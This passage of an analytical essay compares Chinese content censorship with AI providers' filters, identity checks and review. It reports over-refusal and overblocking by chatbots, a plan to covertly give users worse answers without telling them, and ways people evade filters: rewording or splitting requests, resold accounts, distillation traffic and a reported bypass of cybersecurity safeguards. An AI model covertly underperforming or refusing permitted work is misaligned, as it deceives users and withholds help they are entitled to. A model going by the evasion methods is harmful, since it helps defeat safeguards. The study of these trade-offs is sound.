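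Outer filters are easier to adjust for particular users. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Had it built those safeguards into the weights, it would have needed a different model for each group. But an outer filter protects only the provider's own service. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets whatever the model learned in training, but not the filter on the company's servers.

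### Retraining the author

Unlike a platform, which can't retrain its users, an AI provider can retrain the model that wrote a prohibited text, and China's interim measures require it to. The provider can train on the exchanges the filter catches, since each is an example of what the model should have handled differently. In WeChat's system, the slow checks only add one more file to an index, whereas retraining can change how the model responds to a whole class of requests, including ones nobody has made yet.

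A provider can even alter the model's behavior for a single request. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier language models without telling the user, according to the model's documentation quoted by Willison (2026). The methods included changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's activations in a chosen direction, and applying a small set of extra trained weights. The user would have received a worse answer, much as Baidu users get narrower search results. By September, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 listed frontier model development among the categories that can stop a request or switch it to another model, and on its page for Opus 5.5 Anthropic promises a visible notice whenever the model switches.

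Retraining is slower than adding a keyword, and it can't reach copies of a model people have already downloaded. It doesn't make filters unnecessary, since Cunningham and colleagues list training models to resist disguised requests as future work. A mistake in training also spreads as widely as a successful correction. A platform that wrongly bans the woman in Chengdu silences one person, but a provider that trains its model to avoid criticising hospitals withholds help from everyone with a complaint like hers.

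## How users get around identity checks and filters

An identity check records who opened an account, but someone else may be using it now. A filter catches what its builders anticipated. Evasion is deliberate behaviour that exploits these weaknesses to get prohibited content past a filter or hide who sent it. Some people use someone else's account, and some write prohibited content in a form the filter doesn't recognise. Others move to a service with no checks.

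### Accounts that belong to someone else

A woman in Chengdu could post a hospital complaint from her cousin's account. The platform's record would correctly show who registered the account, but it would lead the police to the cousin instead of her.

Strangers also sell accounts. Some years ago, a month-old WeChat account cost about 55 yuan and a two-year-old one with real-name registration cost about 230 yuan (roughly $34), according to Celia Chen in the South China Morning Post, who took the prices from a trading site. The more expensive account was also older, so verification alone doesn't account for the price difference. The site later closed, but the trade continued. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with 24-hour automatic delivery and a product category labelled "real-name verified".

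Fraud rings are large buyers of registered accounts and phone numbers. Yang (2026) reports in *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that suppliers sell them bulk-registered social media accounts, phone numbers and bank accounts. In May 2025, Shanghai police uncovered a ring whose leader had posed as an outside instructor at a college. He persuaded students to register phone cards, then had them use the phones to connect overseas fraudsters with victims. Every card belonged to a real person with a genuine ID, so the phone shop's identity check could not detect the scheme.

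China bans this trade under Article 31 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), which forbids anyone to illegally trade, lease or lend internet accounts and phone cards, or to help others pass real-name verification. Offenders lose their proceeds and pay a fine of one to ten times that amount, or up to RMB 200,000 if they earned less than RMB 20,000. Serious cases can also bring 15 days' detention. For someone who sells one account at the old price of RMB 230, the maximum fine is about 870 times what they earned. Sellers who expected to pay it more than once in 870 sales would lose money, but the fine deters little if they expect never to be caught.

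In 2021 the CAC targeted vendors who sold or lent game accounts to children, soon after the government limited minors to three hours of gaming a week (Caixin's *China Moves to Close Loophole That Lets Kids Beat Online Gaming Limits* (2021)). Between January and November 2025, prosecutors charged more than 29,000 people with assisting online crime, according to China Daily (2026). That offence covers much more than selling accounts, and we can't tell from the number of prosecutions whether the market shrank.

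The Ministry of Public Security evidently thinks the market is still large. The explanatory note to its *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law 2026 Draft* (2026) says criminals now use "black cards" and "black accounts" in large numbers, more than thirteen years after real-name registration became a national requirement. The draft would ban mass registration, holding without good reason many accounts that other people opened, and helping to restore accounts that a platform has lawfully banned. It had not become law by 16 February 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

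The draft's main measure against traded accounts would require providers to verify users again when an account behaves abnormally, and more often in places and periods with a lot of online crime. The 2022 law already requires new checks on accounts suspected of fraud. A separate CAC draft of July 2026 would make internet services carry out "dynamic verification" of account information, according to Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*. A second face scan should stop a buyer who has lost touch with the seller, but it does less against renting, because the owner can still pass the scan, perhaps for another fee.

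Repeated checks also give the state more chances to deny people access. The draft's blacklist can bar offenders from basic services such as SIM card registration, and Human Rights Watch warns that the police could use it to punish dissidents.

### Resold access to AI models

AI companies face a similar market, partly because they refuse to serve some countries. Researchers in China want models that the developers don't offer there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a shadow market where they can buy access, although the developers' terms forbid resale.

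Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes how access to Claude is resold. Account merchants supply logins to a reseller, whose server forwards customers' requests to Anthropic as if they were its own. Few participants handle more than one or two steps in this supply chain, so banning one reseller leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts and internet address but has no direct way to tell which customer sent which request.

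Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material. One reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the laboratories' traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the collection harder to detect.

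Those figures are from February 2026, two months before Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a selfie, so they don't show how well that check works. Qian's evidence on what happened next is less direct because it comes partly from informal conversations and online discussions. She reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person, and that people also use forged documents and deepfakes. As a precedent, she cites Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for under $30. Many users never face Anthropic's check. Qian writes that she uses Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore and had not triggered it.

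These people may be held responsible for fraud if criminals reuse their faces or documents to open bank accounts, a risk that the buyers avoid. The resellers' customers take risks too, because the reseller can read everything they send. Some developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling conversation logs, though nobody has established how common such sales are. Customers also may not get the model they paid for. In one audit of 17 resellers that Qian cites, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official version scored about 84%.

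### What an account costs an attacker

Suppose a verified account costs $30 and lasts for 20 prohibited requests before the provider bans it, and 1 request in 100 gets past the filter. The attacker needs 100 requests for each success on average, which uses up five accounts, so a success costs about $150. In general the cost is *c* ÷ (*n* × *p*), where *c* is the price of an account, *n* the number of attempts it lasts and *p* the chance that one attempt succeeds. (Someone who needs only one success, and throws away whatever is left of the last account, pays slightly more, about $165.)

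| Price of an account | Attempts before a ban | Attempts that succeed | Accounts cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 20 | 1 in 100 | $150 |
| $30 | 10 | 1 in 100 | $300 |
| $30 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,500 |
| $30 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 |
| $3 | 20 | 1 in 100 | $15 |

These numbers are invented, although $30 is close to the old WeChat price and the price of an iris scan. In this example, verification makes abuse more expensive but does not prevent it. A spammer who earns a dollar from each success will give up at $150, but that cost will hardly deter a criminal who expects to extort a million dollars from a hospital. Identity checks and filters also multiply each other's effect. In the table, making the filter ten times harder to beat and banning accounts four times sooner raises the cost fortyfold.

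The assumption of 20 attempts favors the provider when requests look ordinary. Anthropic's figures imply roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, or less than five cents per exchange if every account cost $30. The constant success rate is also a simplification, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, making later successes cheaper until the provider notices and changes the filter.

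Resale can even lower the price of access. Qian found access to Claude sold for as little as 10% of the official price. Resellers can charge so little because they split flat-fee subscriptions among several customers, collect free credits in bulk and sometimes use accounts bought with stolen cards. Each customer pays only a fraction of the cost of getting an account verified. Providers should therefore track the grey-market price of access as well as the number of impostors their ID checks reject.

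### River crabs and the thirty-fifth of May

Someone posting under their own name can still disguise what they write. Mandarin has only about 400 distinct syllables, not counting tones, so most words sound like several others. When China's leaders promoted a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, internet users joked that the censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. To get the joke past filters, they wrote "river crab" (*héxiè*), which sounds almost the same as "harmony" (*héxié*). The two words use different characters, so a keyword filter for "harmony" doesn't catch "river crab", but Chinese readers recognise the pun.

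Other disguises rely on dates, appearance or images instead of sound. People have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. The toad joke about Jiang Zemin relies on his appearance. In November 2022 protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and people posted pictures of blank paper in sympathy. Software that extracts text from images gets nothing from these pictures.

Platforms respond by adding the new expression to their blocklists. The more common the expression is in ordinary use, the more permitted posts they block along with it. "35 May" has no ordinary use, so blocking it removes almost no permitted posts. Blocking "river crab" also removes recipes and restaurant menus. A platform can spare most posts about amphibians by blocking only those that contain both "Jiang" and "toad", but users can drop "Jiang" and trust their readers to understand. The platform then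 has to let the joke through or block all posts that mention toads.

Filters can catch ordinary language before users have invented coded terms to replace it. Citizen Lab found that WeChat began blocking terms related to the Communist Party's 19th congress more than a year before it opened in October 2017, and kept updating the list as the date approached. The list covered criticism but also many neutral references to central policy and party ideology, so a message repeating official slogans could trigger the filter too.

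Coded language is of limited use for reaching a wide audience, because once millions of people understand a joke, the platform's staff do too. Each replacement phrase loses some readers, and a post that only insiders can follow is less likely to start a protest, so censors can tolerate quite a lot of such posts.

Users can get around AI filters in a similar way, by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. But only the model has to interpret the request, so the user loses nothing by disguising it if the model can still tell what it means.

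### Leaving for another service

Chinese users who leave domestic platforms usually go to foreign sites that the state blocks. They can reach these sites with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the authorities had not launched a full crackdown on VPNs because Chinese and foreign companies needed them to do business. Instead, the authorities punish some individuals. Batke and Edelson mention a programmer who had to pay more than RMB 1 million for using a VPN, and other users who went to prison. In 2024 police began questioning people just for following a particular account on X. The police ministry's draft law would add fines and up to 15 days' detention for supplying tools that help others reach blocked foreign content.

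An AI company has no police to stop its users from switching to an open-weight model on their own computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put such models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the gap did not necessarily widen again. Epoch AI estimates that the gap across general abilities averaged about four months in the first part of 2026.

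A model half a year behind the frontier can still do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Some open-weight models also refuse very little. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

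Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. This is probably right for abilities that open models already have. The argument is less convincing for the newest abilities, because a six-month delay is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, provided defenders get the better model first and users install the repairs. A delay helps less when there is nothing to repair. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous six months later, unless governments have used the time to restrict the ingredients.

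### When a leaky filter is still worth having

Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests and a filter stops 900 of them. If 60% of the people it stops then get the same help from a downloaded model, the filter has prevented 360 harms, not 900. If those harms are scams or harassment, preventing 360 may still be worthwhile, as long as the filter doesn't block too many permitted requests. Most people don't try one tool after another to find one that will help them misbehave. Batke and Edelson observe that Chinese users may try to get a joke past the censors, but few will risk openly calling for rebellion.

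A filter that people can sometimes get around is therefore most useful against harms that are small individually and serious only in large numbers, or against people with little to gain. It is a poor final safeguard where one success could kill thousands. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts lets through ten in a thousand, and those ten are likely to come from the people who tried hardest. The filter can still be worth running in such cases, because it makes these people spend money and time and gives the provider more chances to notice them, but the provider should not release a dangerous capability on the assumption that the filter will stop every attempt.

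A filter also becomes less useful as other models match the provider's. A provider could test the best downloadable model on each prohibited category every few months. If that model gives the same help the filter blocks in a category, the filter mainly stops casual users, and the provider has less reason to accept its false positives.

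## What the filter blocks by mistake

Filters stop some people who have asked for nothing prohibited. A keyword may match too much, or a classifier may misclassify a vaccine researcher as someone making a weapon. But often the provider knowingly blocks many harmless requests, because letting a prohibited one through would be much worse for the provider than blocking a harmless one.

### When blocking is cheaper than answering

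Suppose a classifier estimates that a request is harmful with probability p. Answering a harmful request costs the provider C_miss, which might include a fine or a scandal. Blocking a harmless request costs it C_block, perhaps because an annoyed customer cancels a subscription. On average, answering costs the provider p × C_miss and blocking costs it (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

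p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If letting a harmful request through costs the provider 99 times as much as blocking a harmless one, the provider saves money on average by blocking any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. That includes a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The provider weighs only its own losses from wrongful blocks and misses. A patient who can't find out whether two drugs interact may lose far more than the provider loses from one unhappy customer, and the victims of an attack may lose more than any fine. The provider's threshold for blocking can therefore be too low or too high for everyone else. In China it is probably too low, because platforms aren't fined for wrongful deletions. To use invented figures, if a regulator notices one miss in 1,000 and fines the platform RMB 500,000, the average miss costs RMB 500. If each wrongly deleted post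 costs the platform RMB 0.50 in lost advertising, the platform saves money by blocking anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being prohibited.

A fallback to a weaker model also lowers the threshold for blocking. The user still gets an answer, so a mistaken block does less harm to both the user and the provider. If a fallback halves C_block in the 99-to-1 example, the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.5%, and the provider has a reason to block more requests, including more harmless ones.

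A regulator can discourage wrongful blocks by penalizing them. China's national standard does this to a limited extent by testing models on a bank of questions they must not refuse, but the test does not cover the filters around the model.

The formula works only if p is a real probability. A classifier score of 0.01 doesn't show that one in 100 requests with that score is harmful unless someone has checked a sample of them.

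### A thousand prohibited requests among ten million

Prohibited requests are rare on most services, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and its filter catches 95% of those 1,000. The table compares two rates at which the filter might wrongly flag permitted requests.

| | Wrongly flags 0.5% | Wrongly flags 0.05% |
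|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Permitted requests flagged | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| All flags | about 50,900 | about 5,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 16% |

Even a filter that wrongly flags only one permitted request in 200 will flag far more permitted requests than prohibited ones, because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by almost 10,000 to one. Catching all 1,000 prohibited requests instead of 950 would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate would raise that share much more.

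A provider may still be content with the worse filter. If each miss costs it 99 times as much as a wrongful block, blocking everything in the 0.5% column costs about 50,000 units in wrongful blocks and saves about 94,000 units in misses. The provider comes out ahead even though 98% of the requests it blocked were harmless. (It could do better still by letting through the flagged requests with the lowest scores.)

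Low false-positive rates are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested software that screens plans for editing human genomes, including plans written by AI agents. The software refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but at 95% confidence the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be as high as 1%. The plans came from only three templates. If plans from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to three cases than 288, and the upper limit rises to 63%.

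Few outside auditors run tests large enough to show that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests. That would take about 6,000 harmless requests with none blocked, even if the requests were independent.

### Facts about COVID-19 on WeChat

In early 2020, people in China urgently needed to talk about a new disease. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) shows how much of that talk WeChat's filter could block. Between 1 January and 15 February, the researchers sent the text of news articles to a test group chat and, when an article was blocked, identified the words that had triggered the filter.

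Citizen Lab found 516 blocked keyword combinations about the COVID-19 outbreak. Of these, 51 referred neutrally to policies that the authorities had already confirmed or that media available in China had reported, such as the lockdown of Wuhan. Another 23 contained factual information about the disease, mostly from articles that people in China could read. Together these two groups make up 14% of the list. Many of the 192 combinations about national leaders were also neutral, but Citizen Lab doesn't give a count.

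Some rules were very broad. One blocked any message that contained both "US Centers for Disease Control" and "coronavirus". If the woman in Chengdu had sent her family group a summary of American advice on the virus, relatives with mainland numbers would not have received it. Another rule combined "pneumonia", "disease control and prevention", "virus" and "medical journal", which would block much ordinary conversation between doctors.

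Citizen Lab suggests that companies censored neutral and factual messages to avoid official reprimands. On 5 February the internet regulator named Tencent, which owns WeChat, among the companies whose platforms it would inspect for harmful content about the virus. The researchers found 132 blocked keyword combinations in January and 384 in the first half of February. The increase fits this explanation, but news coverage of the virus had also grown a lot by then, which gave the researchers more sensitive text to test.

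The number of rules does not show how many harmless messages WeChat blocked, because one broad rule can stop more messages than a hundred narrow ones. The sample also contained more articles from Chinese state media than from other sources, which probably made neutral rules easier to find and critical ones harder. The list kept growing, and by May Citizen Lab had found more than 2,000 blocked COVID-19 keywords, according to the South China Morning Post.

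There is clearer evidence of a mistake at the livestreaming platform YY, which began blocking 45 terms related to the outbreak on 31 December 2019. On 10 February it dropped five of them, including "pneumonia patient" and "virus infected", and kept the rest, including "Wuhan seafood market". The five were shorter and broader on average than the others. Citizen Lab suspected, but could not be certain, that YY removed them because they blocked too many conversations that weren't sensitive. If so, the company itself concluded that its rules were too broad, after enforcing them for about six weeks early in the outbreak.

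### Deliberate suppression and error

Other WeChat rules probably worked as intended. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the virus in December 2019, and the authorities reprimanded him for spreading rumours. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020. According to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020), WeChat blocked references to him as the public came to see him as a martyr. A typical rule applied only when "coronavirus", "human-to-human" and "Li Wenliang" appeared together, which is so narrow that it was probably deliberate.

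A false positive occurs when a filter blocks something its rules allow. If the rules forbid mourning a doctor, blocking the mourners' posts is not a false positive, however wrong the rule is, and a more accurate filter would block more of them. An auditor therefore has to assess how much the rules forbid separately from how often the filter blocks something they allow, because better technology can improve only the filter's error rate.

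Audits of Chinese chatbots mostly measure deliberate suppression. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek's R1 model, in Chinese, to comment on each one. They also asked the model about 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

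| | Sensitive topics (646) | Control topics (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or blank reply | 12 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Reasoning on the topic, but an answer with none of its keywords | 72 (11.1%) | 0 |

Counting only refusals would have missed six out of seven cases of suppression. Suppression was most common on the legal system, politics and history. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in the other model's answers. This is weaker evidence, because two models can word the same reasoning differently.

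The control group is too small to show that DeepSeek rarely suppresses harmless topics. If it suppressed them as often as the sensitive ones (13%), there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no cases among the 20 controls. The controls are also neither sensitive nor about China, so they differ from the other topics in two ways. Harmless Chinese subjects, such as train timetables or noodle recipes, would have been a better test for overblocking. The closest substitute is the 37 topics about technology, science, the environment and rural life. Censors had removed articles on all of them, but the researchers detected no suppression by DeepSeek.

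An audit through the programming interface can also miss the filters that ordinary users meet. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested the public websites of five chatbots in March 2025. They asked each chatbot 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and two forms of written Chinese, repeating each version five times. DeepSeek's website blocked 38% of the questions in simplified Chinese at least once, whereas 1.9% of topics got an error or blank reply in the other audit. The website's filter probably explains an important part of this gap, but not all of it, because the two audits used different questions and DeepSeek models.

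One of the 80 questions was "Who is the leader of China?" In each language, DeepSeek's website withdrew its answer in at least four of five attempts. Ablove and colleagues link this to the appearance of Xi Jinping's name, although naming him is legal and state media do it constantly. DeepSeek could have decided that an insulting answer about Xi would be so damaging that it should withdraw nearly every answer that mentions him. This is an extreme case of the threshold formula, and a better example of overblocking than most of the other results.

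The five companies operated under the same laws but blocked very different amounts. For questions in simplified Chinese, the share blocked at least once ran from 6% on ByteDance's Doubao to 76% on Baidu's chatbot, with Qwen at 30% and Kimi at 49%. Some of this variation may reflect different models rather than different attitudes to risk, since a model that already avoids a subject gives the outer filter less to block. Still, companies seem to have a lot of room to decide how cautious to be.

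Filters on answers also gave inconsistent results. Across all services and languages, these filters blocked the answer to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 in all five attempts. This can happen even with a consistent filter, because the model writes a different answer each time. A user whose harmless question fails might ask it again if they realise that a filter was responsible.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist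 who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive subjects that people can look up on Baidu, a censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models were worse or more cautious in general, they should have refused these about as often as the rest of the questions. The result points to deliberate suppression more than to indiscriminate caution. But most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu warn that an observational study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

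### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately overblocked for safety reasons when it released Claude Fable 5, and the case is unusually well documented. At the launch on 9 June 2026, the company warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes correct blocks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also limits what someone can reach through a small gap in the filter, usually to harmless material just inside the boundary. The threshold formula leaves out this second benefit because it treats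 each request separately and does not account for attackers who probe for gaps.

Anthropic set the widest margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company intentionally blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model instead. It had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Dangerous biology is also hard to tell apart from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

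Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed everyone's access to the model by weeks or months. The argument is fairly strong, because programmers got a better model sooner and biologists still got answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available. But it justifies a broad filter only while the company is working on a narrower one, and it is little help to someone who paid for Fable 5 to use it in a laboratory.

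After AI researchers objected to hidden limits on work with language models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Overblocking also made it harder for outsiders to check what Fable 5 could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

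Fable 5's cybersecurity filter became stricter after launch. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July and worked with the government on a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

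Yet Anthropic had found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and it said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. By the company's own account, the extra false positives therefore added little protection against this technique. But the miss had hurt Anthropic badly, since it led to almost three weeks without its best public model. Chinese platforms have the same kind of incentive when they widen their filters after a fine, although their regulators want very different things blocked.

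In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

If the tests behind the 85% figure used the same requests before and after, at least 85% of the original filter's biology fallbacks were probably for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Many of the requests it still wants to block also come from legitimate researchers. Anthropic gives no starting number, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the new classifier still diverts. The company also doesn't report how many more harmful requests it misses, saying only that the classifier still "generally" triggers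 on harmful and dual-use research.

Much professional work remained blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from the autumn, advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, and tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to "expect high fallback rates". The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. If a student uploads a textbook with a chapter on toxins, a question about a different chapter might go to the weaker model.

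Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, and charges separately for any answer from the fallback model. It does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and only in categories where it says false positives are lowest. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The policy discourages people from probing the biology filter, but it also makes honest users pay for some of the filter's mistakes, which gives Anthropic less reason to fix them.

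Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to weaker models under the current model. The page directs teams whose legitimate work is disrupted to Anthropic's verification programmes.

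### Who is left behind when others verify

Verification can reduce overblocking because it gives the provider information that the request does not contain. A question about how a toxin damages nerves might have a 2% chance of being harmful if it comes from an anonymous account and a 0.1% chance if it comes from a hospital's toxicology department. If the provider blocks requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, it blocks the anonymous user and answers the hospital.

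The same reasoning can make things worse for people who don't verify. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests about toxins, its classifier can't tell which are harmful, and the service blocks any request whose chance of harm is above 1%. The service then offers verification, and the people behind 8,000 of the harmless requests accept, but nobody with harmful intentions does.

| | 200 harmful requests | 50 harmful requests |
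|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm before verification | 2%, so the provider blocks everyone | 0.5%, so the provider answers everyone |
| Chance of harm among the 2,000 unverified requests | 10%, so the provider blocks them | 2.5%, so the provider blocks them |
| Harmless requests blocked before | 9,800 | 0 |
| Harmless requests blocked after | 1,800 | 1,950 |

If there are 200 harmful requests, verification unblocks 8,000 harmless ones and leaves nobody worse off. If there are only 50, verification leads the provider to block 1,950 harmless requests that it used to answer, along with the 50 harmful ones. This happens because verified users leave the anonymous group, which makes the remaining users look more suspicious even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

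Fable 5's biology filter resembled the case with 200 harmful requests, because Anthropic had blocked nearly everything from the start. Verification for biologists was therefore an improvement on the launch. But it could reduce the pressure to improve the ordinary filter, because hospitals and drug companies can complain effectively and have less reason to once they have special access. People without that access might include a self-taught programmer, a student waiting for a replacement identity card or a patient who doesn't want a company to link a passport to questions about a disease. The August update helped these people because it narrowed the filter for everyone, including users who hadn't shown an ID.

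Sometimes a lack of identity information causes overblocking. In June, the export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off American users as well. Collecting identity records from every user in advance would have let it keep serving Americans, but foreigners would still have lost access. On WeChat, identity information makes overblocking worse for people in China, because accounts with a mainland phone number get the stricter filter.

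A provider can reduce these problems by narrowing the filter as far as is safe before asking anyone for a document. It should also measure wrongful blocks separately for verified and unverified users, because a single average could improve when professionals move to a more permissive filter, even if everyone else is blocked more often.

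## Staff review, notice and appeal

After software flags something, a person can release it, remove it or act against the account. Users who learn of the decision can contest it, and their complaints are one of the few ways a provider finds out that its filter was wrong.

### What reviewers added to keyword lists

The best evidence on what reviewers contribute comes from a 2013 experiment reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts that their team had written by hand. The posts were about either protests and other real-world collective action or policies and officials, and on each topic some supported the government and others criticised it.

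Sixty-six of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. Across all 100, software held 40% of the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those held, or about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. Reviewers usually read held posts within a day or two, but a post that nobody read would also never appear.

Writing about collective action raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The researchers estimated that automatic holding contributed only 0.3 percentage points of this increase (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 1.6), which suggests that the software was poor at finding these posts. Nearly all of the increase came from reviewers, who released posts that the software had wrongly held and deleted others that it had let through. The software's keywords were so crude that they caught posts praising a new anti-corruption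 policy because the posts contained the word "corruption".

The 0.3-point estimate is less secure than the rest of the experiment. The researchers randomised the posts' topics but not which posts the sites held, so they had to assume that held and published posts did not differ in other ways that affected censorship. The result also comes from keyword matching in 2013, and today's classifiers are better.

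King and colleagues also set up their own Chinese forum, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to run it. Automatic review was off by default, but a site owner could hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers extrapolated from this one vendor's advice to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

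Government-run sites held more posts for review than private ones. Based on interviews, the researchers believe this is because a government employee who lets a protest post through can lose their job immediately, whereas a private site has an incentive to publish as much as it can to attract users.

### Deletion within minutes

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how quickly Weibo deleted posts. From July to September 2012 they checked the accounts of about 3,500 users once a minute. Of the deletions they attributed to censors, about 5% came within eight minutes of posting, nearly 30% within half an hour and about 90% within a day. Some came more than a month later.

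The researchers had chosen these users because Weibo often deleted their posts. On 20 July they counted 1,056 such deletions, while a University of Hong Kong project following around 300,000 popular users counted 54. The deletion speeds therefore apply to people who wrote about sensitive subjects, not to Weibo users in general.

At the time, Weibo users wrote about 70,000 posts a minute. Zhu and colleagues calculated that reading them all, at 50 posts a minute per worker, would take 1,400 people at once, or 4,200 across three eight-hour shifts. But each worker would have to read 24,000 posts a shift without a break. At ten seconds a post, Weibo would have needed 35,000 people across the three shifts. The researchers reasonably concluded that software must have done much of the reviewing.

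Software also let each reviewer delete many posts at once. Early on 27 July, Weibo deleted 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people" within five minutes. The posts were by different users, were two to five days old, and had no source or picture in common. Someone had probably just noticed the phrase and searched for every post that used it. Copies of a reposted message also usually disappeared within minutes of each other. A reviewer who recognises a new joke or rumour can remove thousands of posts with one decision, but a mistaken decision can remove just as many.

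### Reviewer numbers and working conditions

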